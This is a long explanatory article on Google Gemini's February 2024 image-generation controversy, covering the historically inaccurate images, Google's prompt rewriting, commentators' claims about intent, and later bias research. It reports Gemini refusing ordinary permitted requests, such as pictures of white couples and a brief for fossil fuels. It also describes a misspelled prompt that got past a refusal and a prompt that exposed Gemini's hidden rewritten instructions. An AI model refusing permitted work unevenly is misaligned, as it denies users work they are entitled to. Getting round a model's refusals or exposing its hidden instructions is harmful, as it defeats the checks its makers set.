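# Steve Sailer on Google Gemini's image generation in February 2024

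## Steve Sailer and the Gemini images of February 2024

In February 2024, people using Google's chatbot Gemini found that it drew German soldiers of 1943, popes, Vikings and the American founders as men and women of many races. Screenshots spread on X, and on 22 February, three weeks after launching the feature, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people. It began to restore the feature six months later. Google blamed adjustments that its staff had made to the system without thinking them through. Critics, most of them on the political right, suspected an ideology behind those adjustments. Steve Sailer, an American columnist known mainly for his writing on race and heredity, was among those who commented on the episode.

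Sailer worked in marketing research for almost two decades before turning to journalism full time. He wrote for the conservative magazine National Review in the 1990s. Later he spent years as a weekly columnist for Taki's Magazine and a daily blogger for The Unz Review and VDARE, a site opposed to immigration. He also has his own site, stevesailer.net. He writes about sport, real estate, crime and immigration, and often about race and IQ. In the 1990s he popularised the term "human biodiversity" among right-wing readers for the view that human populations have inherited differences in traits including intelligence. Opponents call the term a euphemism for scientific racism. The Critic's *Why this new book will pass unnoticed* (2024), a sympathetic profile, says Sailer believes that races differ in average intelligence and that the difference probably has a genetic component, but acknowledges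 that many experts on intelligence and genetics think the claim is false.

Admirers value Sailer for spotting what other journalists miss. Compact's *Behind Steve Sailer's Rise* (2023) credits him with setting off the scrutiny that discredited Rolling Stone's false 2014 story of a gang rape at the University of Virginia, by linking to a sceptical blog post on which he had been the only commenter. The activist Charlie Kirk called him "one of the most talented noticers". Breland (2024), in *The Far Right Is Becoming Obsessed With Race and IQ*, explains that parts of the right use "noticer" for someone who believes racial inequality is biological. Sailer's anthology, published a month after the Gemini episode, is titled *Noticing*. His critics consider this noticing pseudoscience. Compact's *Against the Eugenicons* ranks him as perhaps the most influential of a group of amateurs who pass stereotypes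 off as genetics, and Ahmari (2024), in *America's dime-store Nietzscheans*, calls him a "racial-hereditarian guru". The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), which monitors extremist groups, quotes a 2021 column in which Sailer asked whether it was racist to call fear of anti-white rhetoric silly on the ground that African Americans "aren't capable of organizing something really bad". The SPLC and the Columbia Journalism Review have described him as a white supremacist or white nationalist. Sailer rejects both labels and calls himself a "citizenist".

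### The feature and its launch

An image generator is a model (a program that has learned from examples) that turns a written request, called a prompt, into a picture. It learns from a very large number of captioned pictures. Gemini users typed prompts into an ordinary chat window, and a separate image generator, Imagen 2, produced the pictures, usually several at once.

Tuning means adjusting a model's behaviour after its main training, either by training it further or by giving it standing instructions that apply to every user. Google senior vice president Prabhakar Raghavan wrote in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (2024) that the company had tuned Gemini's picture feature to avoid violent and sexually explicit images and depictions of real people. Tuning can also lead a model to refuse a request and return a line of explanation instead of a picture. Such refusals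 made up a good part of the complaint against Gemini.

Google added the image generator to its chatbot, then still called Bard, on 1 February 2024 (SiliconANGLE, 2024), and renamed the chatbot Gemini later that month. The feature was free and worked in English in most countries. Google promised "custom, wide-ranging visuals" in its launch announcement, *Bard's latest updates*, and listed its safeguards: limits on violent, offensive and sexual content, filters against pictures of named people, and a watermark in the pixels. The announcement did not mention race or ethnicity. Three weeks later, after complaints spread, Google's product lead and then Raghavan wrote publicly that the company had designed the feature for users around the world.

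### The pictures and the refusals

Complaints about Gemini's images grew in the week of 19 February. A former Google employee wrote on X that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist", and attached the results of prompts for a Swedish woman, an American woman and others. Nearly all the women in them looked like people of colour. On Wednesday 21 February, the complaints shifted to historical images. An account named End Wokeness posted images of founders, Vikings and popes together, and Reason (2024) reprinted the post the next day. Frank J. Fleming, a writer for the satirical site The Babylon Bee, proposed a "new game" of trying to get a white man out of Gemini. Morris (2024) reports in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that Elon Musk joined in and called the chatbot "woke" and "racist".

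Adi Robertson noted in *Google apologizes for 'missing the mark' after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis* (The Verge, 21 February) that most, but not all, of the people who pushed the story were on the right. Some accounts alleged a plot to keep white people out of the pictures, and at least one hinted in antisemitic code at who was responsible. But one person who posted the images of German soldiers defended the aim of showing diversity in some cases and objected only that Gemini did it without nuance.

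The soldiers are the best documented of the historical pictures. Econlib's *An AI Bot Hallucinating about DEI* (2024) lists four results for the prompt "Generate an image of a 1943 German soldier": an Asian woman, a black man, what appeared to be a very young man, and a woman medic, possibly also from an ethnic minority, tending what looked like a wounded American. A user who had posted such pictures told The New York Times that Gemini refused at first but complied when he asked again for a German "Solidier". Bangkok Post's *Google stops AI from creating human images after inaccuracies*, a reprint of the Times report, adds that he would not give his full name, so the detail about the misspelling depends on his word.

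The evidence for the pictures does not depend on Sailer. Gemini refused Robertson's requests for German soldiers of the period on a desktop computer, but a colleague at The Verge used the mobile app and received a set with what appeared to be a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. That set does not fit harsher descriptions, such as the one in Platformer's *Google hits pause on Gemini's people pictures* of a chatbot that is asked for German soldiers and generates "not a single white one".

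Robertson also found a case that the viral posts had missed. When prompted for a US senator from the 1800s, Gemini produced pictures it labelled "diverse", apparently showing three women of colour and an Asian American man. The first woman to serve in the Senate did so in 1922, and she was white. Because a reporter typed this prompt and published the result, it is better evidence than any anonymous screenshot.

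Users' images showed the Founding Fathers as people of colour, and one user, Mike Wacker, wrote that asking for more historical accuracy had made the pictures less accurate. But when the reporter, Robertson, asked Gemini for the Founding Fathers on 21 February, it returned groups of almost exclusively white men in white wigs. The difference could be due to chance, since image generators give different pictures each time, or to a hurried fix, since Google said that same afternoon that it was already working on the problem.

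The evidence for the popes and Vikings also comes from users' screenshots. Fleming's post showed two popes, one a South Asian woman and the other a Black man, according to GNET, a research network that studies online extremism. GNET traced the screenshot's spread to the message board 4chan. *The Great Black Pope and Asian Nazi Debacle of 2024* (Brown, 2024) uses images of popes from a second X user. Gemini refused one Verge reporter's request for Vikings but answered Robertson's.

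There are still decent grounds for trusting these screenshots. Mike Solana wrote in Pirate Wires' *Google's AI Is an Anti-White Lunatic* that he had assumed they were fakes, but ran a few queries himself and found they were not. The headline shows that Solana is not neutral, but he did start out doubting. Google, which had good reason to expose a forgery, accepted that Gemini had produced inaccurate historical pictures.

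The reported refusals were a separate fault. Gemini made pictures of Chinese and Black couples when users asked for them, but refused requests for white couples. In screenshots that the Times described, the chatbot replied that it could not make pictures "based on specific ethnicities and skin tones", to avoid stereotypes. Applied evenly, that rule would have excluded the Chinese and Black couples as well. Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, complained to Google on X: "You straight up refuse to depict white people."

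Thompson's sentence was too strong if taken literally. White people appeared among the soldiers in the images The Verge obtained, among Robertson's founders, and in Robertson's results for "an American woman", which included two women who looked white. The screenshots show unequal treatment of prompts that named a race. No reporter in this early coverage describes repeating the test with couples, but Raghavan came close to conceding the unequal treatment when he wrote that a request for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should produce one and that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse pictures of any particular group.

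### Google's response

Google posted its first statement on X on the afternoon of Wednesday 21 February. It acknowledged "inaccuracies in some historical image generation depictions" and said it was working to improve them immediately. It added that generating a wide range of people was "generally a good thing", because people around the world use Gemini, "but it's missing the mark here". Google did not apologize or mention the refusals, although The Verge's headline called the statement an apology. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, posted separately that Google would keep reflecting its global user base for open-ended prompts, such as a person walking a dog, and would tune the system further for historical ones.

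Google paused Gemini's generation of images of people on the morning of Thursday 22 February. Some reports said it had halted the image tool altogether, but the company's statement covered only "the image generation of people" and promised an improved version "soon". Anyone who asked for a picture of a person got a message that Google was working on the feature and would give notice when it returned. By then the New York Post had put the story on its cover, and House Republicans had reposted the cover with the caption "Joe Biden's America".

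Raghavan apologized publicly in a post on Friday 23 February, writing that Google was "sorry the feature didn't work well" and that some of the images were "inaccurate or even offensive". The post attributed the failure to tuning that made no exception for cases where showing a range of people was plainly wrong, and to a model that had become far more cautious than Google intended. AP's *Google says its AI image generator would sometimes overcompensate for diversity* called this a "partial explanation". Raghavan said Google would test the feature extensively before turning it back on, but declined to promise that Gemini would never again produce something embarrassing or offensive.

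Four days later, on the evening of Tuesday 27 February, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, sent a memo to staff. The news site Semafor obtained the memo, which Google confirmed, and published it in full in *Google CEO calls AI tool's controversial responses 'completely unacceptable'* (Albergotti, 2024). By then users had also found troubling text answers, including one that equated Elon Musk's influence on society with Adolf Hitler's. Pichai wrote that some of Gemini's responses had offended users and "shown bias", which was "completely unacceptable and we got it wrong". "Bias" was a stronger word than the "inaccuracies" of the week before. But the memo was addressed to employees and did not include the word "sorry", so the public apology was still Raghavan's.

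Pichai promised structural changes, new product guidelines and a better process for launching products. He also promised stronger "evals and red-teaming", meaning standard tests of a model's answers and exercises in which testers try to provoke bad ones. He did not say who was responsible or what the structural changes would be. Michigan Public's *Google CEO Pichai says Gemini's AI image results "offended our users"* (2024) reports that he pledged a relaunch within weeks, but in the text that Albergotti printed, Pichai gave no date and wrote that Google would "keep at it for however long it takes".

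Google did not announce the return of people to Gemini's images until 28 August 2024, which Axios covered the same day in *Google updates Gemini's AI image creator and resumes generating people* (2024). Google's *New in Gemini* describes an early version that would reach paying subscribers "over the coming days", in English. A newer image generator, Imagen 3, had replaced Imagen 2. Google reported technical improvements, better evaluation sets, red-teaming and clear product principles, a list close to the one in Pichai's memo. It still ruled out photorealistic pictures of identifiable people and any depiction of minors. In early 2025, 9to5Google reported that pictures of people were starting to work for users of the free version too.

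## What Sailer said the images showed

A search found no text by Sailer on the Gemini images, though he may have written some. The case for an ideological motive therefore appears below under the names of the commentators who published it.

Two sources connect Sailer with AI. One is Helen Andrews's March 2023 profile of him in Compact, which opens with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, declining a request for a Steve Sailer tweet. It said his tweets were often divisive, which "goes against OpenAI's values of promoting kindness and respect". Andrews offered this as a sign of how widely people shun Sailer. Her other examples were major publications that are afraid to cite him and a Florida university that disciplined a professor for linking to one of his articles.

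So another company's chatbot was refusing requests on moral grounds almost a year before the Gemini episode. I would not conclude much more than that, because Andrews gives only one reply and no comparison with a divisive writer on the left. A chatbot's explanation of its own refusal is also generated text, and may not reflect a rule that anyone at OpenAI wrote about Sailer.

The other source, the podcaster Razib Khan's notes to a joint episode with Sailer and the writer Richard Hanania, is later and less substantial. Khan lists robot taxis among the subjects he discussed with Sailer but does not mention Gemini. He also writes that Sailer defended affirmative action for black Americans, which Khan expected to surprise many listeners. Sailer's reputation could therefore easily be a poor guide to his view of Gemini.

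### The argument for ideological tuning

Ideological tuning is the charge that a company tuned its model to express the political or moral views of the people who made it. Pieced together from several critics, the argument against Google has four steps:

1. Gemini's errors ran in one direction.
2. People at Google put that direction in. It did not come from the training data.
3. Nobody stopped the product before launch.
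4. The pictures therefore show what Google's staff believe, or what they dare not question.

There is good evidence that Gemini's errors leaned away from showing white people. If Gemini had simply been bad at history, it should have produced white Zulu warriors as well as black Vikings. In *The Gemini Incident Continues*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, stressed that Gemini refused requests unequally. Some results did include white people, so this was a strong tendency rather than a fixed rule.

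The German soldiers are an awkward case for the critics, though, because an employee who wanted to flatter minorities would probably not have dressed them as Nazis. Quillette's *Google and the Gemini Debacle* (2024) called the pictures racist in two ways, because they erased white people and put "Nazis in blackface". Mowshowitz mocked The New York Times for dwelling on the second offence when he thought the first was the story. But the second offence helps explain the cause, because it seems to have come from a general instruction that nobody had limited rather than from a wish to present any particular group well.

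The critics have the stronger argument that Google introduced the slant in Gemini's images. Pictures of real popes and of German soldiers from 1943 show almost all white men, so a model that only imitated them would have drawn white men. Raghavan's apology also blamed tuning. From the New World's *Google Gemini's Woke Catechism* cited a paper that Google released with Gemini 1.5, a newer language model, and argued that the methods it describes are very similar to those OpenAI had used to push ChatGPT to the left. The paper is at best indirect evidence about the pictures, because they came from a separate image generator.

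Several critics then moved from claiming that people caused these results to claiming that people wanted them. Quillette's subtitle says that someone "deliberately engineered" the failure. Shriver (2024) wrote in *Gemini AI exposes the progressive playbook* that Gemini's aversion to white people was "plainly cultivated by its overlords". Both phrases fail to distinguish between two things that Google's staff might have intended. They could have deliberately told the system to vary the people it drew without intending it to draw an Asian woman in a German uniform. The pictures alone cannot show whether they also intended images like that, which is a question about how Google built the feature.

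The failure to stop the launch is harder for Google to explain. Nate Silver, the American election forecaster, wrote on 23 February that Gemini was "behaving exactly as instructed". He called asking it to draw a group of people, such as Vikings or ice hockey players, "the base case, not an edge case", and said the real puzzle was how a company worth $1.8 trillion had approved something so predictable. Either nobody at Google tried such prompts, which would be carelessness, or somebody tried them, saw the results and approved them or kept quiet. The argument for ideological tuning depends on the second explanation.

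Critics point here to Google's culture. The investor Paul Graham, whom Reason quoted the day after the images spread, called them a "self-portrait" of that culture. In March, *Google's Woke AI Wasn't a Mistake. We Know. We Were There* (Block and Reingold, 2024) reported the views of several former Google employees, who traced the failure to a company that put diversity, equity and inclusion ahead of excellence. One described "policing my own actions and language" every day at work. Such testimony makes it believable that a worried tester would have said nothing, but it describes only the atmosphere and comes from people who had left. The article also opens with the claim that Gemini's Nazis were "almost exclusively" black, which does not fit the mixed set that The Verge obtained.

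The argument is strongest when it doesn't assume a plot. Suppose that at Google in early 2024, employees had to justify limiting diversity in a product but not adding it. A tester who saw a black pope would then have had a reason to let it pass, and the fault would have reached the public even if no employee wanted black popes. This version explains the German soldiers, which the cruder versions do not, and it fits Google's statement that it had failed to make exceptions.

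This conclusion claims less because it accepts either "believe" or "dare not question", which are very different findings about a company. It is also difficult to refute, since a staff of true believers or of frightened sceptics would confirm it. A record of what testers saw before the launch and what they said about it would help to decide which is true.

### Solana, Thompson and Douthat

Three commentators with large readerships took the pictures in different directions within days.

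Mike Solana's essay, which Pirate Wires (2024) published on 21 February, is the most accusatory. Solana said he had stopped paying attention to stories about evil chatbots because dishonest writers had spent over a year using unusual requests to trick the programs into shocking answers, which they then published. He thought Gemini was different because its output was "what the AI was trained to do" rather than a mistake, and in his view it was trained to erase white people from history. He therefore treated the output as a racial dogma that Google was enforcing on its users. His distinction between a trick and an ordinary request is sound, and Silver drew the same one two days later, but it shows only that the behaviour was built in, not what the builders intended.

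Ben Thompson at first gave a milder explanation, writing on the day Solana's essay appeared that the most generous interpretation was that Google had tuned its models so aggressively because it was scared of criticism. He found that shameful in a company whose mission is to organise the world's information. Within a week he had changed his mind, and he explained why in Stratechery. Users had moved on from Gemini's images to its text. It had declined to help promote meat or write a brief for fossil fuels, had called libertarians the moral equals of Stalin, and had given no clear answer on whether Hitler or the repeal of net neutrality rules did more harm. Thompson reasoned that a timid company would not express such opinions. Silver also repeated one such absurd answer, and described the answers' common viewpoint as "the politics of the median member of the San Francisco Board of Supervisors".

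Thompson's new explanation was corporate culture, with Microsoft as the precedent. Microsoft's staff once celebrated a new phone system by parading mock hearses for the iPhone and the BlackBerry, when their own phones were already doomed. Thompson drew on the organisational scholar Edgar Schein, who held that a successful company's basic assumptions become impossible to debate and that its people will distort what they see to keep them. Microsoft's monopoly in Windows had protected one such assumption, and Thompson argued that Google's monopoly in search had likewise protected its assumption that it had a duty to tell users what to believe. He pointed to a leaked video of a staff meeting at which Google executives expressed dismay at the 2016 election result. Google had replied that nothing said at the meeting suggested that political bias influenced its products.

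Thompson wanted Google to remove employees who had joined to pursue a political programme and the managers who had let them, "up to and including CEO Sundar Pichai". That is a drastic remedy for the evidence he had. A meeting in 2016 is weak evidence of who tuned an image generator seven years later, and the text answers prove conviction only if somebody tuned Gemini to give them, since a chatbot can also pick up opinions from its training data. Thompson allowed that Google's managers may just have wanted to build products without being yelled at, though he added that this was not leadership.

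In *Should We Fear the Woke A.I.?*, reprinted in The San Juan Daily Star, the conservative New York Times columnist Ross Douthat (2024) focused less on Google's motives than on how much they matter. He imagined a 1956 science fiction story called "The Truth Engine", about computers that can answer any question, and supposed it would end by revealing a secret. He then weighed two reactions to Gemini. An alarmed reader will conclude that Google was merely too blatant this time and that a subtler bias in the same direction runs through the whole modern internet. A relaxed reader will reply that there is no single Truth Engine, that people would stop using Google's search if it gave answers like Gemini's, and that much of the internet was laughing at Gemini, not least on Elon Musk's platform.

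Douthat also argued that such lapses matter more if AI becomes much more powerful. The relaxed reaction works only while people can see the error and go elsewhere. Users can easily spot a black Viking, but not a slant in an answer they cannot check. Thompson had a similar worry and proposed releasing models openly, so that no company's viewpoint would be the only one available. Neither Douthat's warning nor Thompson's remedy depends on Solana being right about Google's intentions, because users get the same wrong answers if a company distorts its product out of fear or by accident.

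## How the images came about, and whether Google intended them

Earlier image generators had the opposite fault. When a prompt leaves a detail open, a model tends to draw whatever appeared most often in its training pictures. Thao Phan, in *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*, cites a study in which OpenAI's DALL-E 2 drew white men 97% of the time for prompts such as "CEO" or "director".

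The same tendency put people of colour in stereotyped roles. Gizmodo's *Google Tells Anti-Woke Babies That Gemini's Black Vikings Missed The Mark* cites a Washington Post investigation which found that another generator, Stable Diffusion, drew food stamp recipients as Black almost every time, although 63% of recipients are white. A researcher also repeatedly asked a third generator, Midjourney, for a picture of a Black African doctor treating white children, but never got one.

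So Google had a real defect to correct. Retraining the model on better pictures would fix it thoroughly, but Phan notes that this is often impractical for a company that has already put time and money into a model. Rewording the request is much cheaper.

### Prompt rewriting

In prompt rewriting, software changes or adds to the user's prompt before the image generator receives it. Google did not invent this technique. OpenAI began doing something similar with DALL-E in 2022, adding words such as "African" or "Asian" to prompts. McKay, in *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images*, quotes OpenAI's announcement, in which OpenAI limited the technique to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, like "firefighter". Casey Newton of Platformer later noticed ChatGPT editing his prompts in the same way.

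In Gemini, the chatbot stood between the user and the image generator, Imagen 2. Tom's Guide's *Google made Gemini an 'over cautious' middle manager* takes its title from that position. For the German soldier, the process would have gone roughly like this:

1. The user types "Generate an image of a 1943 German soldier".
2. Gemini recognises a request for a picture, and a language model turns it into several prompts with ethnicity or sex added, such as "an Asian woman as a German soldier in 1943" and "a Black German soldier in 1943".
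3. Imagen 2 receives the rewritten prompts and draws what they describe.
4. The user sees an Asian woman in German uniform beneath a request that mentioned neither Asians nor women.

The wording in the second step is only an illustration. Mike Solana's *Google's Culture of Fear*, the most detailed published account, gives a different example, in which "Show me an auto mechanic" becomes a request for a laughing Asian mechanic in overalls, an African American woman with a wrench and a Native American in a hard hat. Unnamed people close to the project told Solana that a small language model was used only to rewrite prompts, and that it was trained on examples another language model generated from a diversity instruction several pages long.

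There is other evidence that Gemini rewrote users' prompts. McKay reports that about two weeks before the pause, an AI specialist named Peter Gostev published a prompt that made Gemini display the text it was sending to the image generator, and that this text contained added ethnicities. Users also reported that when they ended a prompt with "with a sign that says", the added words appeared on a sign in the picture.

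A rule like this suits a prompt such as "a person walking a dog". Dog walkers can be of any race, so a varied set of pictures is accurate, and it helps a company that does not know what its users expect to see. "A 1943 German soldier" doesn't mention race either, but the date and the army make the soldier's race almost certain. A rule that checks only whether the user has named a race, like the one OpenAI announced, treats both prompts alike. The software needs some knowledge of history to tell them apart.

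### Google's explanation and its gaps

Raghavan attributed the faults to two causes. The model was tuned to show a range of people, with no exceptions, which explains the soldiers and popes. The refusals came from excessive caution, as he wrote that the model had over time begun to mistake harmless prompts for sensitive ones. Noahpinion's *This is not a good way to fight racism in America* also distinguishes the two faults. It says that text requesting "diverse" people was added to every prompt, that the system interpreted "diverse" as non-white, and that the model was separately trained to refuse explicit requests for white people.

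Jack Krawczyk had already defended the rule itself in the statement that Morris quotes, tying it to Google's AI principles and writing that "we take representation and bias seriously". He conceded only that historical prompts "have more nuance to them". Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, also defended the rule in Barcelona a few days later. Mobile Marketing Magazine's *MWC 2024* (2024) quotes him as calling it "a well-intended feature" that Google had applied "too bluntly". This is the overcorrection account, in which Google applied a remedy for one bias where it did not fit and so produced another error.

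That account fits the historical pictures well but the refusals poorly, because growing caution does not explain why Gemini drew Black couples but refused to draw white ones. Newton thought the refusals were a bug, mainly because Google's first statement had praised a wide range of people.

Google's explanation that its audience is worldwide is also incomplete. According to McKay, Adobe used the location in a user's profile to decide which ethnicities its generator should show, unless the prompt named one. Gemini did not use location this way, although Google often knew users' locations. If Google had only wanted to match its users' surroundings, it could have done what Adobe did.

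Zvi Mowshowitz called the apology disingenuous, largely because it did not explain how Google could have been unaware of the problem. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin came closer to an explanation in early March, when he blamed the pictures "mostly" on a lack of thorough testing (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2024, *Sergey Brin, who 'kind of came out of retirement' to work on AI*).

In his Atlantic essay *The Deeper Problem With Google's Racially Diverse Nazis*, Chris Gilliard (2024) questions the standard by which Google admitted failure. He opens by asking whether there is a right way for Google's AI to create fake images of Nazis, and observes that the company apparently thinks so. The question is fair, because a more accurate fake is also more convincing, but it concerns what Gemini should draw and does not explain what caused the error.

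### An experiment on the same mistake

*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, July 2024) tested whether a general request for diversity is enough to make images historically inaccurate. The study could not include Gemini, because Google had paused its pictures of people, so it used DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0, which are now old models.

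The test set has 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about sex. Each case names a group of people in a historical event and records which races or sexes took part. The language model GPT-4o proposed the events and labelled them from Wikipedia passages. Two volunteers checked 130 cases and judged about 93% of the labels correct.

For each case, the researchers requested a picture showing the faces of representative members of the group. They then repeated the request, either asking for people from diverse racial groups (or genders) or suggesting that anyone could belong to the group irrespective of skin colour or sex. A classifier sorted the faces into seven racial groups. To measure excess diversity, the researchers subtracted the number of racial groups in the historical record from the number in the picture and divided by seven. A picture with four racial groups where the record had one scores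 3/7, or about 43%.

These are the average results on race for DALL-E 3:

| Text sent to DALL-E 3 | Groups correctly shown or left out | Excess diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 64.90% | 18.98% |
| With "diverse racial groups" | 56.63% | 28.44% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.55% | 14.95% |
| With "irrespective of skin colour" | 56.39% | 31.01% |
| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 69.46% | 14.40% |

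Averaged over both additions, the number of racial groups rose in 54.7% of the cases, and accuracy fell in nearly two thirds of those. The paper's headline figure, a 181.66% increase in excess diversity, is the mean of four increases for DALL-E 3, two of which concern sex and start from a very low base. For race alone, the increases were about 50% and 63%. The results on race are safer to rely on, because the paper gives identical figures on sex for both models under one of the additions, which looks like a copying error.

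Even with the plain request, DALL-E 3 depicted too many racial groups. OpenAI's software may already have been rewriting those prompts, as Newton had seen it do in ChatGPT, so the baseline may already include the effect being tested.

Still, the experiment reproduces Gemini's mistake in another company's model. The paper opens with a racially mixed set of Founding Fathers that DALL-E 3 drew after an ordinary request for diversity, so a model can produce such a picture without anyone intending it. The result also reflects badly on Google, because anyone who tried a few dozen historical prompts before the launch would probably have seen the problem.

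The rows with Wikipedia facts show the results of a remedy in which software looked up who had taken part in the event, a language model summarised the findings, and the summary went into the prompt along with the request for diversity. Accuracy was higher than with the plain request. Telling a language model to think step by step was less reliable, because its output could state that only men had been present and then set out how to change that. Mowshowitz had proposed a similar check in February, which was to ask the chatbot how often a given kind of person would appear in the scene and adjust the prompt accordingly. He suspected that he and one engineer could build it in a day.

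Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* (2024) had left open whether changes to prompts could be enough. Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overcorrection*, found reason to think they might be. They used 60 prompts, some open ("farmer") and some that fix a person's sex or race ("pope", "samurai"), and generated 100 images for each. Most models rarely added people who did not belong, but showed too little variety when the prompt was open. These included Google's Imagen 3, the successor to the generator behind the 2024 pictures. Adobe's Firefly showed the most variety but also made the most unsuitable additions. When the researchers had a language model judge the context before rewriting the prompt, Stable Diffusion 3.5 beat Firefly on both measures. The test was small, but it suggests the problem was that Google rewrote prompts without regard to context.

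Other researchers have since tested models for the mistake Gemini made. *Where Fact Ends and Fairness Begins* (2025) tests six language models and four image generators on questions that call for accuracy and others that call for variety, and derives a mathematical limit on how well a model can do at both. *VMDT* (2025) tests video models for the same error, which it calls "overkill fairness". In *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025), Wang, Phan and colleagues asked ten language models 16,000 questions about cases where groups differ, such as the American draft, which applies only to men. They found that existing remedies for bias can backfire in such cases. *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) suggests as an explanation that models may be able to recognise the difference but fall back on equal treatment because it is simpler. Making them identify relevant differences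 before deciding improved their answers, much as checking the context improved the pictures.

Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, requested portraits of people by occupation, home area or surname, 100 for each of 150 prompts, and compared them with American census data. Of the three generators tested, Google's newer Imagen 4 Fast overrepresented white people the most. The audit is poor evidence of what Google wanted in 2024, because Google could have changed its policy after the scandal, and because testing the generator rather than the Gemini chatbot may miss any rewriting the chatbot does. But it does show that the overrepresentation of white people, the problem behind the original rule, was still there in November 2026.

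### What Google intended

The dispute over intent conflates three claims: that Google deliberately told Gemini to vary the people it drew, that Google wanted the absurd pictures, and that the instruction expressed political beliefs.

Google has admitted that the instruction was deliberate. Raghavan and Krawczyk defended its purpose. One of Solana's sources said the team spent "probably half of our engineering hours" on diversity.

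No evidence has emerged that anyone at Google wanted a black pope or an Asian soldier of the Wehrmacht. Solana's sources said that people on the team regarded the non-white Nazis as the real offence, so the team is unlikely to have intended them. But people close to the project also told Solana that the team had received warnings of "overdiversification" before the launch and knew that it was making even harmless results worse. If so, Brin's explanation is incomplete, because Google released the product after somebody had found the fault.

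Solana names no witness to the warning and prints no document. He had called Gemini an "anti-white lunatic" before he did these interviews. He describes "overdiversification" as the technical term for erasing white people from history, but that interpretation is clearly his own. A warning that Gemini put too much variety into pictures of mechanics would be much less damning than one about pictures of popes.

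Mowshowitz thought the predictability of the results was strong evidence that Google intended them, since anyone who adds a demand for diversity to every request, whether or not it makes sense, should expect pictures like these. Yet he gave the staff the benefit of the doubt on whether they had meant to go so far. He guessed that they did not fully realise what Gemini would draw or foresee how it would look to the public, and that Google's internal politics made both problems worse. He also thought Google was rushing to catch up with its competitors. Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Newton that the staff responsible probably had too few resources to do the work properly in the time available.

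Alex Kantrowitz (2024), in *Inside the Crisis at Google*, argues that the culture-war accounts give Google's "organizational coherence a bit too much credit". Solana's reporting supports him surprisingly well, describing thousands of people working on separate pieces, offers of help that got lost between teams, and a company where "nobody's in charge". Solana still blames political dogma, but treats it as a symptom of that disorder. A company this disorganized could easily release something few of its employees would have approved.

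The claim about a political creed is harder to judge. From the New World found its "smoking gun" in the section on stereotypes in Google's Gemini paper. It cited a remark that models were scoring close to 99% for accuracy on certain datasets as a sign of "near total ideological conformity". But datasets that yield accuracy scores are tests, and the remark means that these had become too easy and that Google wanted better ones. It does not show what Google trained Gemini to say. The article ends by asking for donations to an advocacy group, Alliance for the Future.

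The former employees in Block and Reingold's article know Google from inside, but they mostly describe hiring. Shaun Maguire, the best known of them and now a partner at the investment firm Sequoia Capital, worked for Google Ventures, the company's investment arm, and left in 2019, long before Gemini. He says that the firm promised him a promotion and then, under pressure from staff, gave a post at that level to a woman he considered unqualified. Google Ventures called his claims "baseless and factually inaccurate". An unnamed former AI researcher does discuss AI models, saying that a model is "just a reflection of the people who trained it", but doesn't identify any particular decision about Gemini.

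The article also reports that 88% of political donations by Google employees in 2020 went to Democrats, and that engineers had to state the "DEI impact" of tiny software fixes. This makes it quite believable that political convictions influenced the product. Solana adds that the Responsible AI team championed the rewriting system far more than the Trust and Safety team did, so the convictions of a few people may have mattered more than those of the average employee.

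Phan rejects the political reading and blames "brittle" fixes. The essay describes the outrage as "paranoid whiteness", a search for proof of victimhood even in obviously fake pictures. That may help explain why the images spread, but not why Google built the feature as it did, since a clumsy fix can still reflect its makers' politics. The stronger objection to the political reading is that OpenAI and Adobe also adjusted the ethnicity of people in their pictures, and that companies have commercial reasons to do so. Newton mentions the wish to satisfy users everywhere and the fear of bad publicity. Ben Thompson, writing in Stratechery, also first attributed the images to fear of being called biased, but Gemini's text answers changed his mind.

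Krawczyk's appeal to principles shows that Google was acting on a moral view about who should appear in pictures. If that counts as a creed, Google professed it openly, and its competitors acted on something similar. Hostility to white people is a much more serious charge. The soldiers and popes are weak evidence for it, because a careless general rule would have produced them anyway. The uneven refusals are better evidence, but Gemini may have been instructed to treat white couples differently or may have learned the distinction by accident. The instructions and training examples behind the refusals would show which happened, and Raghavan's apology does not discuss them.

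## What later tests say about political lean in chatbots

Outsiders don't have the instructions behind the refusals, so they can only study what Google's models produce. If the pictures reflected a conviction shared across the company, Gemini's written answers should lean the same way, and should have kept leaning that way after Google repaired the picture feature. If the cause was a single rule with poorly set limits, fixing the rule should have ended the problem. Several groups have since measured political lean in chatbots, meaning the tendency of their answers to favour one side of political disputes. They tested text, so their results are better evidence about Google's general habits than about the pictures.

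### Rozado's four methods

A political quiz with fixed answers is the easiest way to measure a chatbot's lean, but people rarely use chatbots that way, and the quiz itself can be slanted. Rozado (2025) therefore combined quizzes with three other methods in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, a report for the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He tested 20 chatbots and six base models, which are trained on raw text but not tuned to be chatbots.

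He first compared the models' vocabulary with that of the US Congress. He took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used far more than Republicans in speeches from 2010 to 2022, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans favoured, such as "tax increases". For each model, he calculated the distance between its use of these phrases and each party's, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure for comparing frequencies. He then subtracted the distance to the Republicans from the distance to the Democrats, so a negative result means the model's wording is closer to the Democrats'. The same calculation on a million news articles from 48 outlets gave results that correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias.

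Every chatbot favoured Democratic phrases, but zero on this scale may not be neutral. Even RightwingGPT, an experimental model deliberately trained to be right-wing, favoured Republican phrases only slightly. Rozado suggests that the Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday English.

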